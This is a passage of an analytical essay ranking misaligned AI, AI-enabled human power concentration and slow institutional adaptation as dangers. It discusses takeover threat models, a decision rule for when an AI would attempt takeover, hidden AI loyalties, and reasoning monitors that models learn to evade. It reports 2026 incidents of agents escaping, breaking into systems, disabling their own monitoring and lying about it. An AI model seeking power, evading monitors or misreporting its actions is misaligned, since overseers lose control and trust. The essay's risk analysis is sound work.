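# Which is the greater danger: misaligned AI, concentrated control of AI, or institutions that adapt too slowly

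## The three dangers and what it means to rank them

People who expect artificial intelligence to become very powerful disagree about what to fear most. Some fear AI that pursues its own goals and takes control away from humanity. Others are more afraid that a few people could use obedient AI to rule everyone else. Still others think that even if neither AI nor a small group seizes power, laws, economies and states may change too slowly to keep serving people once AI does most of the work.

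The ranking matters because money, careers and political attention are limited, and the people who direct them have begun to choose. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a funding call that closed in July 2026, offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year and told applicants to keep tightly to that problem rather than neighbouring ones such as AI safety. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours still puts takeover by power-seeking AI at the top of its list of the world's problems, but its *Extreme power concentration* now counts rule by a few people among the most pressing too. Legislatures can face a starker choice, between policies they cannot combine. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk and therefore argues for spreading AI capabilities as widely as possible, while Naam notes that many AI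 safety thinkers would prefer a smaller set of models under tight control.

### What the terms mean

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It lacks intent alignment, which means reliably doing what the people controlling it want, whether or not what they want is good. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) distinguishes this from value alignment, where the AI follows an impersonal system of values instead of an operator. Much of the disagreement depends on that difference, because engineers who perfected intent alignment would remove the danger from misaligned AI but would also give a would-be dictator an AI that reliably obeys.

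How much harm a misaligned system can do depends on how capable it is. A footnote in *Extreme power concentration*, the LessWrong map of research directions rather than the 80,000 Hours profile of the same title, reads "A misaligned ant hurts nobody". The fear is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many people expect it to arrive through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability that comes from AI doing AI research. The feared event is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power for themselves against human wishes. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses the term in nearly the same way, to mean AI systems seizing power and humans losing theirs as a result.

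In a human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to seize decisive power over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this possibility at the level of a single country. Power concentration is a broader term that means a very small group of people holds most power, whether they seized it or it came to them gradually.

Published definitions of extreme power concentration differ. 80,000 Hours means a world in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. A coup in one country would not meet that definition, because no government today makes all of those decisions. Longview Philanthropy defines it as a small group having "durable control over the lives of everyone else". Stead and Hobbs give the fullest definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Building on the sociologist Max Weber, they define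 power as an actor's capacity to get the results it wants, even when others resist. Extreme concentration has three components: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the new order entrenches itself until it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

Definitions of concentrated power differ on how small the controlling group must be. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) sets the limit at fewer than 25 people. *New 80k problem profile* (Hadshar, 2025), a note introducing the profile Hadshar wrote for 80,000 Hours, reports that some people worry only about one ruler or a handful, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. An oligarchy of two thousand families would count as a catastrophe only under the broader definition. Anyone comparing two estimates of the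 danger should first check which threshold each uses, because a looser threshold raises the estimated probability even if nothing in the world has changed.

Stead and Hobbs also include permanence in the definition. The general term is lock-in, which means a distribution of power or a set of values that nobody can change any longer. They describe several ways it could happen. A ruler with loyal AI no longer needs generals and senior officials who might turn on him. People whose labour and military service have lost their value can't gain leverage by withholding them. Values that developers build into AI systems can outlive the person who chose them. Lock-in brings a dictatorship close to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth, so a dictatorship that ends after forty years doesn't qualify, however terrible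 it is.

Adaptation failure means that institutions change too slowly to prevent, absorb or repair the harm that AI makes possible. Its most discussed form is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any seizure of power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Other forms are more ordinary. For example, Borretti imagines an official, government-funded laboratory that uses AI to run many more experiments on dangerous pathogens and accidentally starts a pandemic. The AI does what the scientists ask and nobody gains any power, but the safety rules were written for slower research and are no longer enough.

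Adaptation failure fits awkwardly with the other two dangers because it is a condition, while the two takeovers are events. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes from the research group Forethought, explains why using an idea credited to Nora Ammann, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Three kinds of check limit power today. The formal checks are law and elections. The second kind is the spread of capital, weapons and the ability to earn a living among many actors, which lets other powerful actors push back. The soft checks are access to information and the tendency of truth to convince better than lies. AI could make some actors so much faster and more capable that many of these checks stop working, and the loss of any one makes the others easier to erode. The LessWrong map of research directions goes further and describes all AI risk as capability outpacing the mechanisms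 that keep it accountable, with misalignment and power concentration as two forms of that problem.

This is partly right, but it makes the dangers hard to compare. Every successful takeover, by AI or by people, is also a case of institutions failing to stop it. Anyone who attributes all takeovers to slow institutions will therefore rank slow institutions first, whatever the evidence. To make the comparison meaningful, adaptation failure should cover only harm that occurs without an AI or a person seizing power.

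### Three tests and three hard cases

In clear cases, we can tell the three dangers apart by who holds power at the end, whether anyone sought it, and how fast it changed hands.

| Outcome | Who holds power at the end | Did anyone seek it? | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems | Yes, the AI systems | Often sudden |
| Human takeover | One person or a small group | Yes, those people | A quick coup or years of erosion |
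| Power concentration without a seizure | A small group | Not as a plan | Years |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular, or many AI systems | No | Usually years |

The Forethought notes put the tests of who holds power and who sought it into a two-by-two grid. They leave out speed because it is distinct from intention, though the two often go together. A cabal of politicians might follow a ten-year plan to hollow out a democracy and then seek power over the rest of the world, which would be slow but deliberate. Or extraordinarily persuasive AI might arrive before anyone has built defences against it, and competing firms might release it because their rivals will. Most people could then lose control of events within months, although nobody planned it. The working test for intention is whether it helps to picture some actor consciously trying to bring about the result. One reader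 objected that anything that survives for long must seek control over its future, so every system seeks power. The reply conceded that the idea of unplanned or "emergent" dynamics was vague, but kept it for lack of a better one.

The notes also give the reason for including "nobody in particular" as an answer. Humans might lose power without it becoming concentrated anywhere. If the world had thousands of separate AI actors and no human ones, power would have shifted, but "concentration" would be a poor description of that shift.

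Davidson and colleagues describe how a chief executive might make AI secretly loyal. The executive orders an AI workforce to build the next generation of systems with a hidden allegiance, that generation passes the allegiance on, and eventually the army buys weapons that carry it. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* works through a similar scenario. Suppose that the executive wins, and that some years later the systems begin to act for themselves. Both stages involve someone seeking power, but the test of who holds it points to the executive at first and to the systems later. It is also unclear whether the weapons count as misaligned during the plot, because they do exactly what their maker wants and the opposite of what the army using them wants. The answer depends on whose intentions matter.

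The second stage is plausible. Finnveden, commenting on the coup report he co-wrote, points out that a person attempting a coup with AI has to trust the AI to hand over the power it seizes. The plotter can't easily use human guards to control the AI during the coup, because most humans oppose the plot.

Finnveden raises an even harder case, in which an AI backs a dictator for its own ends, and asks whether this counts as human or AI takeover. The dictator believes he is in charge, but the AI supports him because a human figurehead is convenient in dealings with other countries, and it is almost certain to prevail in the end. Weber's definition of power as the ability to get one's way over resistance helps somewhat, because it turns the question into who would prevail if the dictator and the AI wanted different things. By that standard, this has been an AI takeover since the coup. But that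 conflict may not have happened yet, so observers at the time, including the dictator, would have no good way to apply the standard.

In the remaining case, nobody plots to take power. Firms that run without human staff undercut those that still pay wages, then spend part of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which firms use economic power to win favourable policy, which brings them more economic power. Who ends up with power depends on whether shareholders can still dismiss the management. If they can, power is concentrated among owners. If AI systems run the firms and the owners merely collect dividends, power has moved to many AI actors. Each firm lobbies deliberately for a particular tax rule or licence, but none need want the population to lose its say. The case is also an adaptation failure, because institutions had time to respond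 and didn't.

A fictional history from 80,000 Hours, set between 2029 and 2035, combines these dangers further. Executives of a leading AI company become powerful enough to seize the council that governs American AI. They never do, because thousands of small nudges from the AI systems that advise everyone else already give them what they want.

### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

Cases like these have persuaded some people that the line between human and AI takeover is not worth drawing. Hadshar records two of their objections. The first is that most takeovers would involve both humans and AIs seeking power, so it would be hard to tell the two kinds apart while the distinction still mattered. The second is that even if it later became clear who had won, most of the value of the future would be lost either way. The Forethought notes partly agree. They describe a messy spectrum between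 human and AI power and see no need to police a line across it, but they invite anyone who thinks one end is clearly better to make the case.

The first complaint is correct but limited. The second assumes that the two outcomes are about equally bad, which is disputed. But the better reason for keeping the categories is that they call for partly different work. Davidson's forum post *AI-enabled coups* compares the two takeover stories. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. They differ mainly in the middle step, where the AI is either misaligned and seeks power for itself, or controlled by a small group and used to seize power for them. Measures that act on the beginning or the end, such as slowing development or monitoring what AI systems do, therefore protect against both. So do audits that search a model for hidden goals, since finding one is progress whether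 an executive planted it or it arose by accident in training.

Measures aimed at the middle step differ in which danger they reduce. Better intent alignment blocks AI takeover but does nothing to stop a small group that already controls the AI. Rules about who may command a military's AI systems constrain a general much more than they constrain a system that ignores commands. Some measures even trade one form of human takeover against another. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to grab power but easier for officials to do so. Perfectly audited and obedient AI would not change the economy of firms without staff. For problems of that kind, Longview Philanthropy's call lists new systems of taxation and redistribution.

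Hadshar observes that people in the field often work on interventions that help with only one of these stories, and that nobody has done much to compare the stories' importance. She suggests that transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, might help with all of them. That seems a reasonable way to hedge. It is also much easier to think of after separating the stories, so the categories are useful even though many real events would fit more than one.

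### Five meanings of "greater"

Two people can agree on every fact about these dangers and still rank them differently, because "greater" has several meanings. The greater danger could be the one that is more likely, would do more harm, would arrive sooner, has fewer people working on it, or is easier to reduce. 80,000 Hours rates problems in a similar way, by scale (which combines likelihood and severity), neglectedness and solvability.

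Comparing the dangers by likelihood is harder than it looks because the estimates rest on different assumptions. nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI does what the people controlling it intend. Estimates of AI takeover mostly describe worlds where alignment fails. Before comparing the two, a reader needs to multiply each estimate by the chance that its assumptions hold. A reader who gives even odds that both of nonplus's assumptions hold should put the chance of concentrated control by that route at under 12%.

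Severity depends partly on values. Most people would call extinction worse than a permanent dictatorship, which would leave people alive, perhaps even rich, but without a say. Still, the question is open enough that one essay is titled *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. Timing also matters, because the danger that comes first may determine whether the others come at all. Longview Philanthropy considers it plausible that hard-to-reverse steps towards concentrated power could happen within five years.

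Estimates of how neglected a danger is go out of date quickly. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working on AI-enabled power concentration, fewer of them full time, and as of September 2025 it knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. Longview Philanthropy's larger funding call followed within a year. The neglect of a danger also doesn't show that extra effort would help. 80,000 Hours says it is hard to tell what works because so few people have tried anything, and that badly executed plans could backfire. It therefore advises most people to bear the risk in mind but not yet work on it directly, which is sensible, though unusual advice for one of the world's most pressing problems.

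An invented example shows how much the ranking can change. Suppose an adviser to a foundation believes the figures below, where the loss is a share of the total value the future could have had.

| Danger | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Part of the risk that 100 more workers would remove | Loss they would avert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 10% | 90% | 9 points | 1% | 0.09 points |
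| Concentrated control | 20% | 40% | 8 points | 4% | 0.32 points |
| Adaptation failure | 50% | 10% | 5 points | 2% | 0.10 points |

Adaptation failure is the most likely of the three dangers. Misaligned AI would do the most damage if it happened, and it also has the largest expected loss (chance multiplied by damage). But if the foundation can pay a hundred salaries, concentrated control is the best use of them by a factor of three, and misaligned AI is the worst. None of these rankings is stable. If the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI were 40%, which some people who study the subject would find moderate, the same hundred workers would avert 0.36 points there, making it the best use of the salaries.

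The table also wrongly treats the dangers as independent. Davidson argues that work against AI-enabled coups is worthwhile even if human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people do it. A commenter under his post replied that this reasoning fails if a human takeover ends the race between AI developers and so prevents an AI takeover. Suppose rule by a small group would destroy 10% of the future's value and AI takeover would destroy all of it. Without a human takeover, the expected share of value lost equals the chance of AI takeover, so preventing coups does harm if that chance exceeds 10%.

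The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion also assumes that human takeovers would replace good and bad futures in equal measure. Finnveden doubts this, because an attempted coup gives misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to seize power for itself. If the AI instead hands power back to the plotter, alignment was probably going well, and the future would probably have escaped AI takeover anyway. On this view, a successful human takeover mostly replaces futures in which nobody would have taken over. Finnveden still accepts part of the commenter's point. Someone who thinks human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover has to check how each measure against coups affects the chance of AI takeover, and the effect will vary.

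### How the debate widened

Borretti traces worry about superhuman machines to an article that the novelist Samuel Butler published in 1863. For most of AI safety's history as a field, misaligned AI ranked as the greatest danger. Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) argues that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. Other concerns were also present early, and Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, treated controlling superhuman AI and protecting democracy as parts of one argument. These concerns gained their own literature in 2025, with *Gradual Disempowerment* in January and the coup report in April. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), the 80,000 Hours profile, also first appeared that April, and she updated it in December. A grantmaker at Coefficient, the funder formerly called Open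 Philanthropy, commented under her announcement that the risk seemed equal to or greater than that of AI takeover, and wondered whether the field's older focus on misalignment had held up. The same month, from outside the field, O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attacked the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only the technology leaders building it can keep people safe. In 2026 the argument spread beyond specialist forums. Stead and Hobbs called a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot for concentrated power. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried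 about AI killing us all*, responded to that month's alarm with a different fear, that some humans will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others.

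## Why some put misaligned AI first

The case for ranking misaligned AI first combines two arguments. The first is that capable AI with the wrong goals will try to take control from people and will succeed. The second is that nobody can rule the world through AI that doesn't obey, so disobedient AI will take over before a would-be ruler can benefit from his victory. Someone who accepts only the first argument can still think dictatorship is the more likely disaster, but someone who accepts both will expect a person racing to build superintelligence for himself to become a victim of it too.

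The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on the technical problem for two decades and defends both arguments. Its leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't act soon, but the power-seeking argument doesn't depend on such a high estimate. It has four premises that can be doubted separately: AI becomes capable enough, some of it has the wrong goals, it seeks power to reach them, and it succeeds. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives all four together a 41% chance, and so can find every step convincing but still think the conclusion is probably false.

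### The power-seeking argument

MIRI expects AI to keep improving past the human level, because computers that match people at a task have seldom stayed level with them for long. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to playing far better than any human in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can add computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. An intelligence explosion could then take AI even further. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company's internal results lead him to expect that progress at the present speed could cause one. He adds that AI could become dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match all of them.

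Sceptics answer that an AI can test moves in Go quickly and easily, but most actions in the real world can't be tested that way. Drug companies and armies learn from slow trials and from how other people react, and greater intelligence can't remove the wait. This argument is part of the view that AI is a normal technology, which spreads only as fast as institutions can adopt it. MIRI concedes that some delays would remain, since a car a hundred times faster would not let anyone shop for groceries a hundred times faster. But it replies that fast thinkers can manage with fewer tests, as the designers of space probes do by planning and simulating at length because every real trial is so expensive. This is a fair reply to doubts about whether AI will become capable enough, but a weaker one to doubts about how soon. If progress takes years, people can watch weaker systems fail and correct them,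 whereas much of MIRI's pessimism comes from the belief that people will get only one try.

The premise about wrong goals starts from the fact that developers don't write an AI's goals. They reward behaviour, and an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until that behaviour becomes common. MIRI separates outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the system at all, and considers inner alignment the more basic problem. Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, but it produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes tracked good nutrition until junk food appeared. Training may likewise instil a rough stand-in for what the developers wanted, which matches their aim in training but diverges from it later.

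Today's models don't fit this story well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned, though he remained very worried about future ones. Hubinger is the Anthropic researcher whose fear of extinction made news in September 2026. Asked to choose between what the model Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what a median human would want, he thought he would probably pick Claude, though it was close.

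MIRI also argues that most goals an AI could have would be terrible for people, so an AI would probably end up with a terrible one. This is the least convincing part of its case, because developers don't draw goals at random. Most strings of letters aren't English, yet writers routinely produce English. The strength of the argument depends on how finely training selects among possible goals, and only experiments can settle that.

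MIRI's better reply is that nobody can run the most important test, because an AI with no way to take over can't show what it would do if it had one. MIRI compares existing tests to giving a candidate for high office some power in a board game, while examiners watch, to find out whether they would abuse real power. An AI that behaves well only while it is weak would pass the same tests as one that would still behave well once it was powerful. Pachocki identifies the same difficulty, which he calls generalization, meaning whether the values taught in training carry over to unfamiliar situations. He writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of it.

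An AI's wrong goals might also show only rarely. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, gave about 90% to the claim that present AI does roughly what its developers and users intend on the vast majority of requests. If that is true now, he gave about 80% to it remaining true up to early superintelligence. He still thought the rare exceptions were enough to put the existential risk from misalignment above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the danger comes from AI that consistently has large unintended goals, although occasional lapses make such AI more likely. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the claim about present AI would also be true of human slaves. A slave may carry out orders almost every day and run at the first safe chance, so a long record of obedience is weak evidence that he would still obey if he could safely escape.

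MIRI argues that an AI with an unintended goal would seek power because completing long, difficult tasks requires persistence. A system that reliably finishes such tasks has to find ways around obstacles, including people who are about to switch it off or change its goals. Money, computers and influence also help with nearly any goal. MIRI compares such a system to Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates them or its opponent.

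But something can be useful for a goal without being worth the attempt. An assistant that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would need a month, so the AI must care about results far enough ahead. The attempt must also beat the alternative of behaving. Let S be how good the world is after a successful takeover, by the AI's own standards. Let F be how good it is after a failed attempt, B how good it is if the AI cooperates, and p the chance of success. An AI that maximises its expected result tries only if

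p × S + (1 − p) × F > B, which means p > (B − F) / (S − F).

If a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth 0, an AI that gets 90 from cooperating needs more than a 90% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile. An AI that gets only 5 from cooperating needs just over a 5% chance. Developers who can't instil perfect values can therefore still make AI safer by making cooperation more rewarding, making takeover attempts more likely to fail, or training in a strong aversion to particular methods, such as lying and hacking. People with conflicting values mostly live together peacefully for similar reasons, since fighting is risky and peace is fairly good for them.

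All of this weakens as p, the chance of success, approaches one. An AI that can hardly fail will try to take control whenever control serves its goal even slightly better than cooperation does. If it has a thousand routes to power, an aversion to some of them just directs it to the others. Cooperation may also become less useful to the AI. A stronger party can gain from trading with a weaker one, and some people hope this would give a superintelligence a reason to keep humans around. MIRI replies that people did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived, but sent the surplus horses to the glue factory. The claim that AI will seek power therefore depends heavily on the claim that it could easily get it, and anyone who thinks takeover would be hard should lower their estimates both that an AI would attempt it and that it would succeed.

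As a minimum estimate, MIRI compares a superintelligence to a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think ten thousand times faster than people, fitting about two hundred years of thought into each week. MIRI argues that it would defeat humanity the way a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one, and that it would give no warning until it was sure of winning.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, doubts that an AI takeover is close, because the reliability of AI agents lags far behind their capability. Waymo spent more than a decade teaching cars to drive before it opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public, and it began in sunny suburbs with roads on a grid. Developers of language-model agents instead released systems that can do a great deal, but not dependably. If a secret takeover plan has fifty steps and the AI gets each one right 98% of the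 time, the whole plan works 36% of the time, and a failure alerts the defenders. At 99.9% per step, the plan works 95% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability would therefore remove most of this protection, and customers who pay for agents are asking for that improvement. Skorburg also expects the gap to close, though he worries more about how people will rebuild their work around AI than about a rebellion.

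Defenders will have AI as well. Pachocki calls the need for defence the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. But that argument holds only if the defending AI is trustworthy, which again depends on its goals.

### What the incidents of 2026 showed

Until 2026, much of the evidence that AI might pursue the wrong goals came from staged tests. That year, agents began to misbehave outside them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (So8res) published the book of that name. In May, agents got loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet. By July they were breaking into other companies' systems. Groups of them coordinated to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to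 *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026).

These incident reports include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed and the company chose to publish. Nobody can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from them without knowing how many agents ran without trouble. But they do show that agents doing ordinary work sometimes break rules and take resources they weren't given, outside researchers' role-play scenarios.

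It is harder to say what these incidents reveal about the agents' goals. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, Moody (2026) objects that the word "rogue" misleadingly treats software as a person. Yet he also recounts how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board for solving tasks together, and made an account whose name matched the administrator's except for one Cyrillic letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that Anthropic wrote to Congress that its own incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter. OpenAI was less certain about two later cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own behaviour, and one agent then falsely denied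 it. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026), the company thought harmless over-persistence might be the cause but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

Pachocki says that when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they kept to one boundary by not tricking people into giving them access. But they did other things that were outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other situations. Their training seems to have worked only in the situations it covered.

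These incidents support the premise about wrong goals in a mild form, since the agents did things their developers did not intend. They also support part of the premise about power, because the agents acquired resources as a means to an end. They don't show that any of the agents had aims beyond its task, and an agent that cheats only to finish a short task has no reason to seek wider control. Still, they weaken the assumption that an AI would need a strange or grandiose goal before it started to collect resources and evade its overseers, because these agents did so while working on ordinary tasks.

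### Why METR judged the present risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering February to July, makes the fullest official case that misalignment is not yet dangerous. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic reasons that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations would very probably have become apparent, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from milder kinds. Its listed limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes and that their capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as they grow.

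In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risk, examined this reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

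Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

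So the review supports doubts that today's AI could succeed in a takeover, but gives almost no support to the view that its goals are fine. Its findings will also go out of date quickly. In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on AI that speeds up AI research, for which Anthropic shared extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If limited capability keeps the risk low, and AI is beginning to raise capability faster, then a finding of low risk for July's models is weak evidence about next year's.

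Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training improved the models or only taught them to game the tests.

### Whether alignment training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic, mostly on two older models. The models faced fictional dilemmas that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost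 three times as much text.

A different kind of training produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the text. The team wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. These conversations look little like the test, because the model itself has no dilemma and takes no action. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate rose to 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AI cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents survived later rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

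Training on advice about other people's dilemmas changed what the model did in its own, which is some of the best evidence that training affects more than surface behaviour. But in the same experiments, training directly on cases like the test improved the score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore score well because it has better values or because it has learned to behave well only in situations like the test, and people can't tell which from the score alone.

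Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can go through identical alignment training and come out with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they trained on beforehand. This gives developers a useful tool, but it also means that alignment training alone does not determine a model's values.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, gave a gloomier assessment. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His claim about what often happens is consistent with the May results, in which Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over surprisingly far. They also acknowledged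 that they could not rule out situations in which Claude would do something catastrophic, and that their methods might stop working on more capable models. They did not think the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

Pachocki similarly fears that a model whose thoughts seem decent at first can, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to distort them to justify whatever achieves the objective. OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read the reasoning that models write out before they act, and to avoid training on that reasoning so that models don't learn to disguise it. He reports that this is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing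 it down. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He is well placed to judge this, and his conclusion is unfavorable to his own employer, but it is still one executive's judgement.

None of these experiments can test the case that worries MIRI most, because none of the models had a real opportunity to take over. They do show that good behaviour can extend to situations not covered in training, but doesn't always, and that nobody can yet reliably predict when it will. This evidence doesn't show that present methods are bound to fail, but the weaker claim that they don't ensure a superintelligence would obey seems right.

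### Why the would-be ruler may lose too

Some people put misaligned AI first because they think it would be just as deadly whether a company, a democracy or a dictatorship built it. Most weapons are under their maker's control, but MIRI compares superintelligence to a bomb that kills its maker and everyone else at an unpredictable moment. On this view, there is no point in making sure that the right people build it first.

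Suppose a tycoon owns a superintelligence that follows his orders literally, and he orders it to end crime in his country. It could do that by getting rid of everyone who lives there. He can add exceptions, but the AI has to decide where each one applies. If he wants an AI that does what he means instead, it has to foresee which results would horrify him, including ones he has never thought about. His wishes also conflict with one another, change when he is drunk or angry, and depend on how a question is worded.

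The AI asks the question, and each conversation slightly changes what the tycoon wants. An AI that doesn't much care what becomes of him may find it easier to make him want simple things than to give him what he wants now. He could end up as a figurehead while the AI makes all the decisions. To avoid that, the AI would have to serve the person he would, on reflection, wish to be. Alignment theorists call this coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what someone would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. They usually propose it for humanity as a whole, but the tycoon needs a version for one person. Engineers who could build that would have solved nearly all of alignment. Until they can, the tycoon's attempt will most likely end with him losing everything, along with the rest of us.

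This is a strong argument about superintelligence, but a tyrant may not need superintelligence. AI that reads everyone's messages, flies drones and replaces disloyal officials can still serve him if it occasionally misunderstands him, because he will correct it. Dictators have always ruled through subordinates who stole, lied and made mistakes. A coup requires a good deal of intent alignment but very little value alignment, and Pachocki considers the usual training very effective in the average case. The incidents of 2026 should worry a plotter somewhat, since an agent that oversteps its instructions could expose the plot, but plotters have accepted worse risks from human accomplices.

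Which danger comes first therefore depends on how much time passes between AI that is capable enough for a coup and AI that is too capable to control. If an intelligence explosion shortens that period to a few months, a plotter has little time to act, and the argument from order mostly holds. If slow experiments and unreliable agents extend it to ten years, the danger of a coup comes first and lasts a long time. The reasons that sceptics of fast progress give for worrying less about AI takeover are therefore also reasons to worry more about human takeover.

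Someone who seizes power with AI also doesn't have to go on to build superintelligence. MIRI's argument applies to him if he does, but if he stops, he may keep his dictatorship with the weaker AI he used to gain it, without anyone needing to solve alignment.

Even if the argument from order is right, it justifies giving less weight to work on who controls superintelligence, not putting all the effort into misalignment. That work helps only in futures where somebody can control superintelligence, so its value shrinks in proportion to the chance of those futures. Suppose, for illustration, that the two disasters are equally bad, and that one more person working on concentrated control would lower its probability in those futures by five times as much as they could lower the overall probability of AI takeover by working on misalignment. Concentrated control is then the better use of that person's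 time if the chance of solving alignment exceeds 20%. Someone as pessimistic as MIRI should still choose misalignment, but someone who thinks alignment is about as likely to succeed as to fail should choose concentrated control, even if they agree that misalignment comes first.

Deciding whom AI should serve also takes time. If engineers solve alignment in the middle of a race, whoever holds the system at that moment will make the decision. Unless the race is halted, rules about who may command superintelligence therefore have to be ready before anyone knows whether it will obey. MIRI wants to stop the race. It proposes that governments build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance how to shut it down. A halt would give people time to work on both alignment and the question of whom AI should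 serve.

The argument from order is useful in practice because it gives people who want power a selfish reason to support a halt. But it only works on people who believe it, and someone who trusts his own engineers to succeed where others failed will not be deterred. Someone who only wants to take over a country, and can do so with AI well short of superintelligence, can ignore the argument.

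## How a few people could use AI to take control

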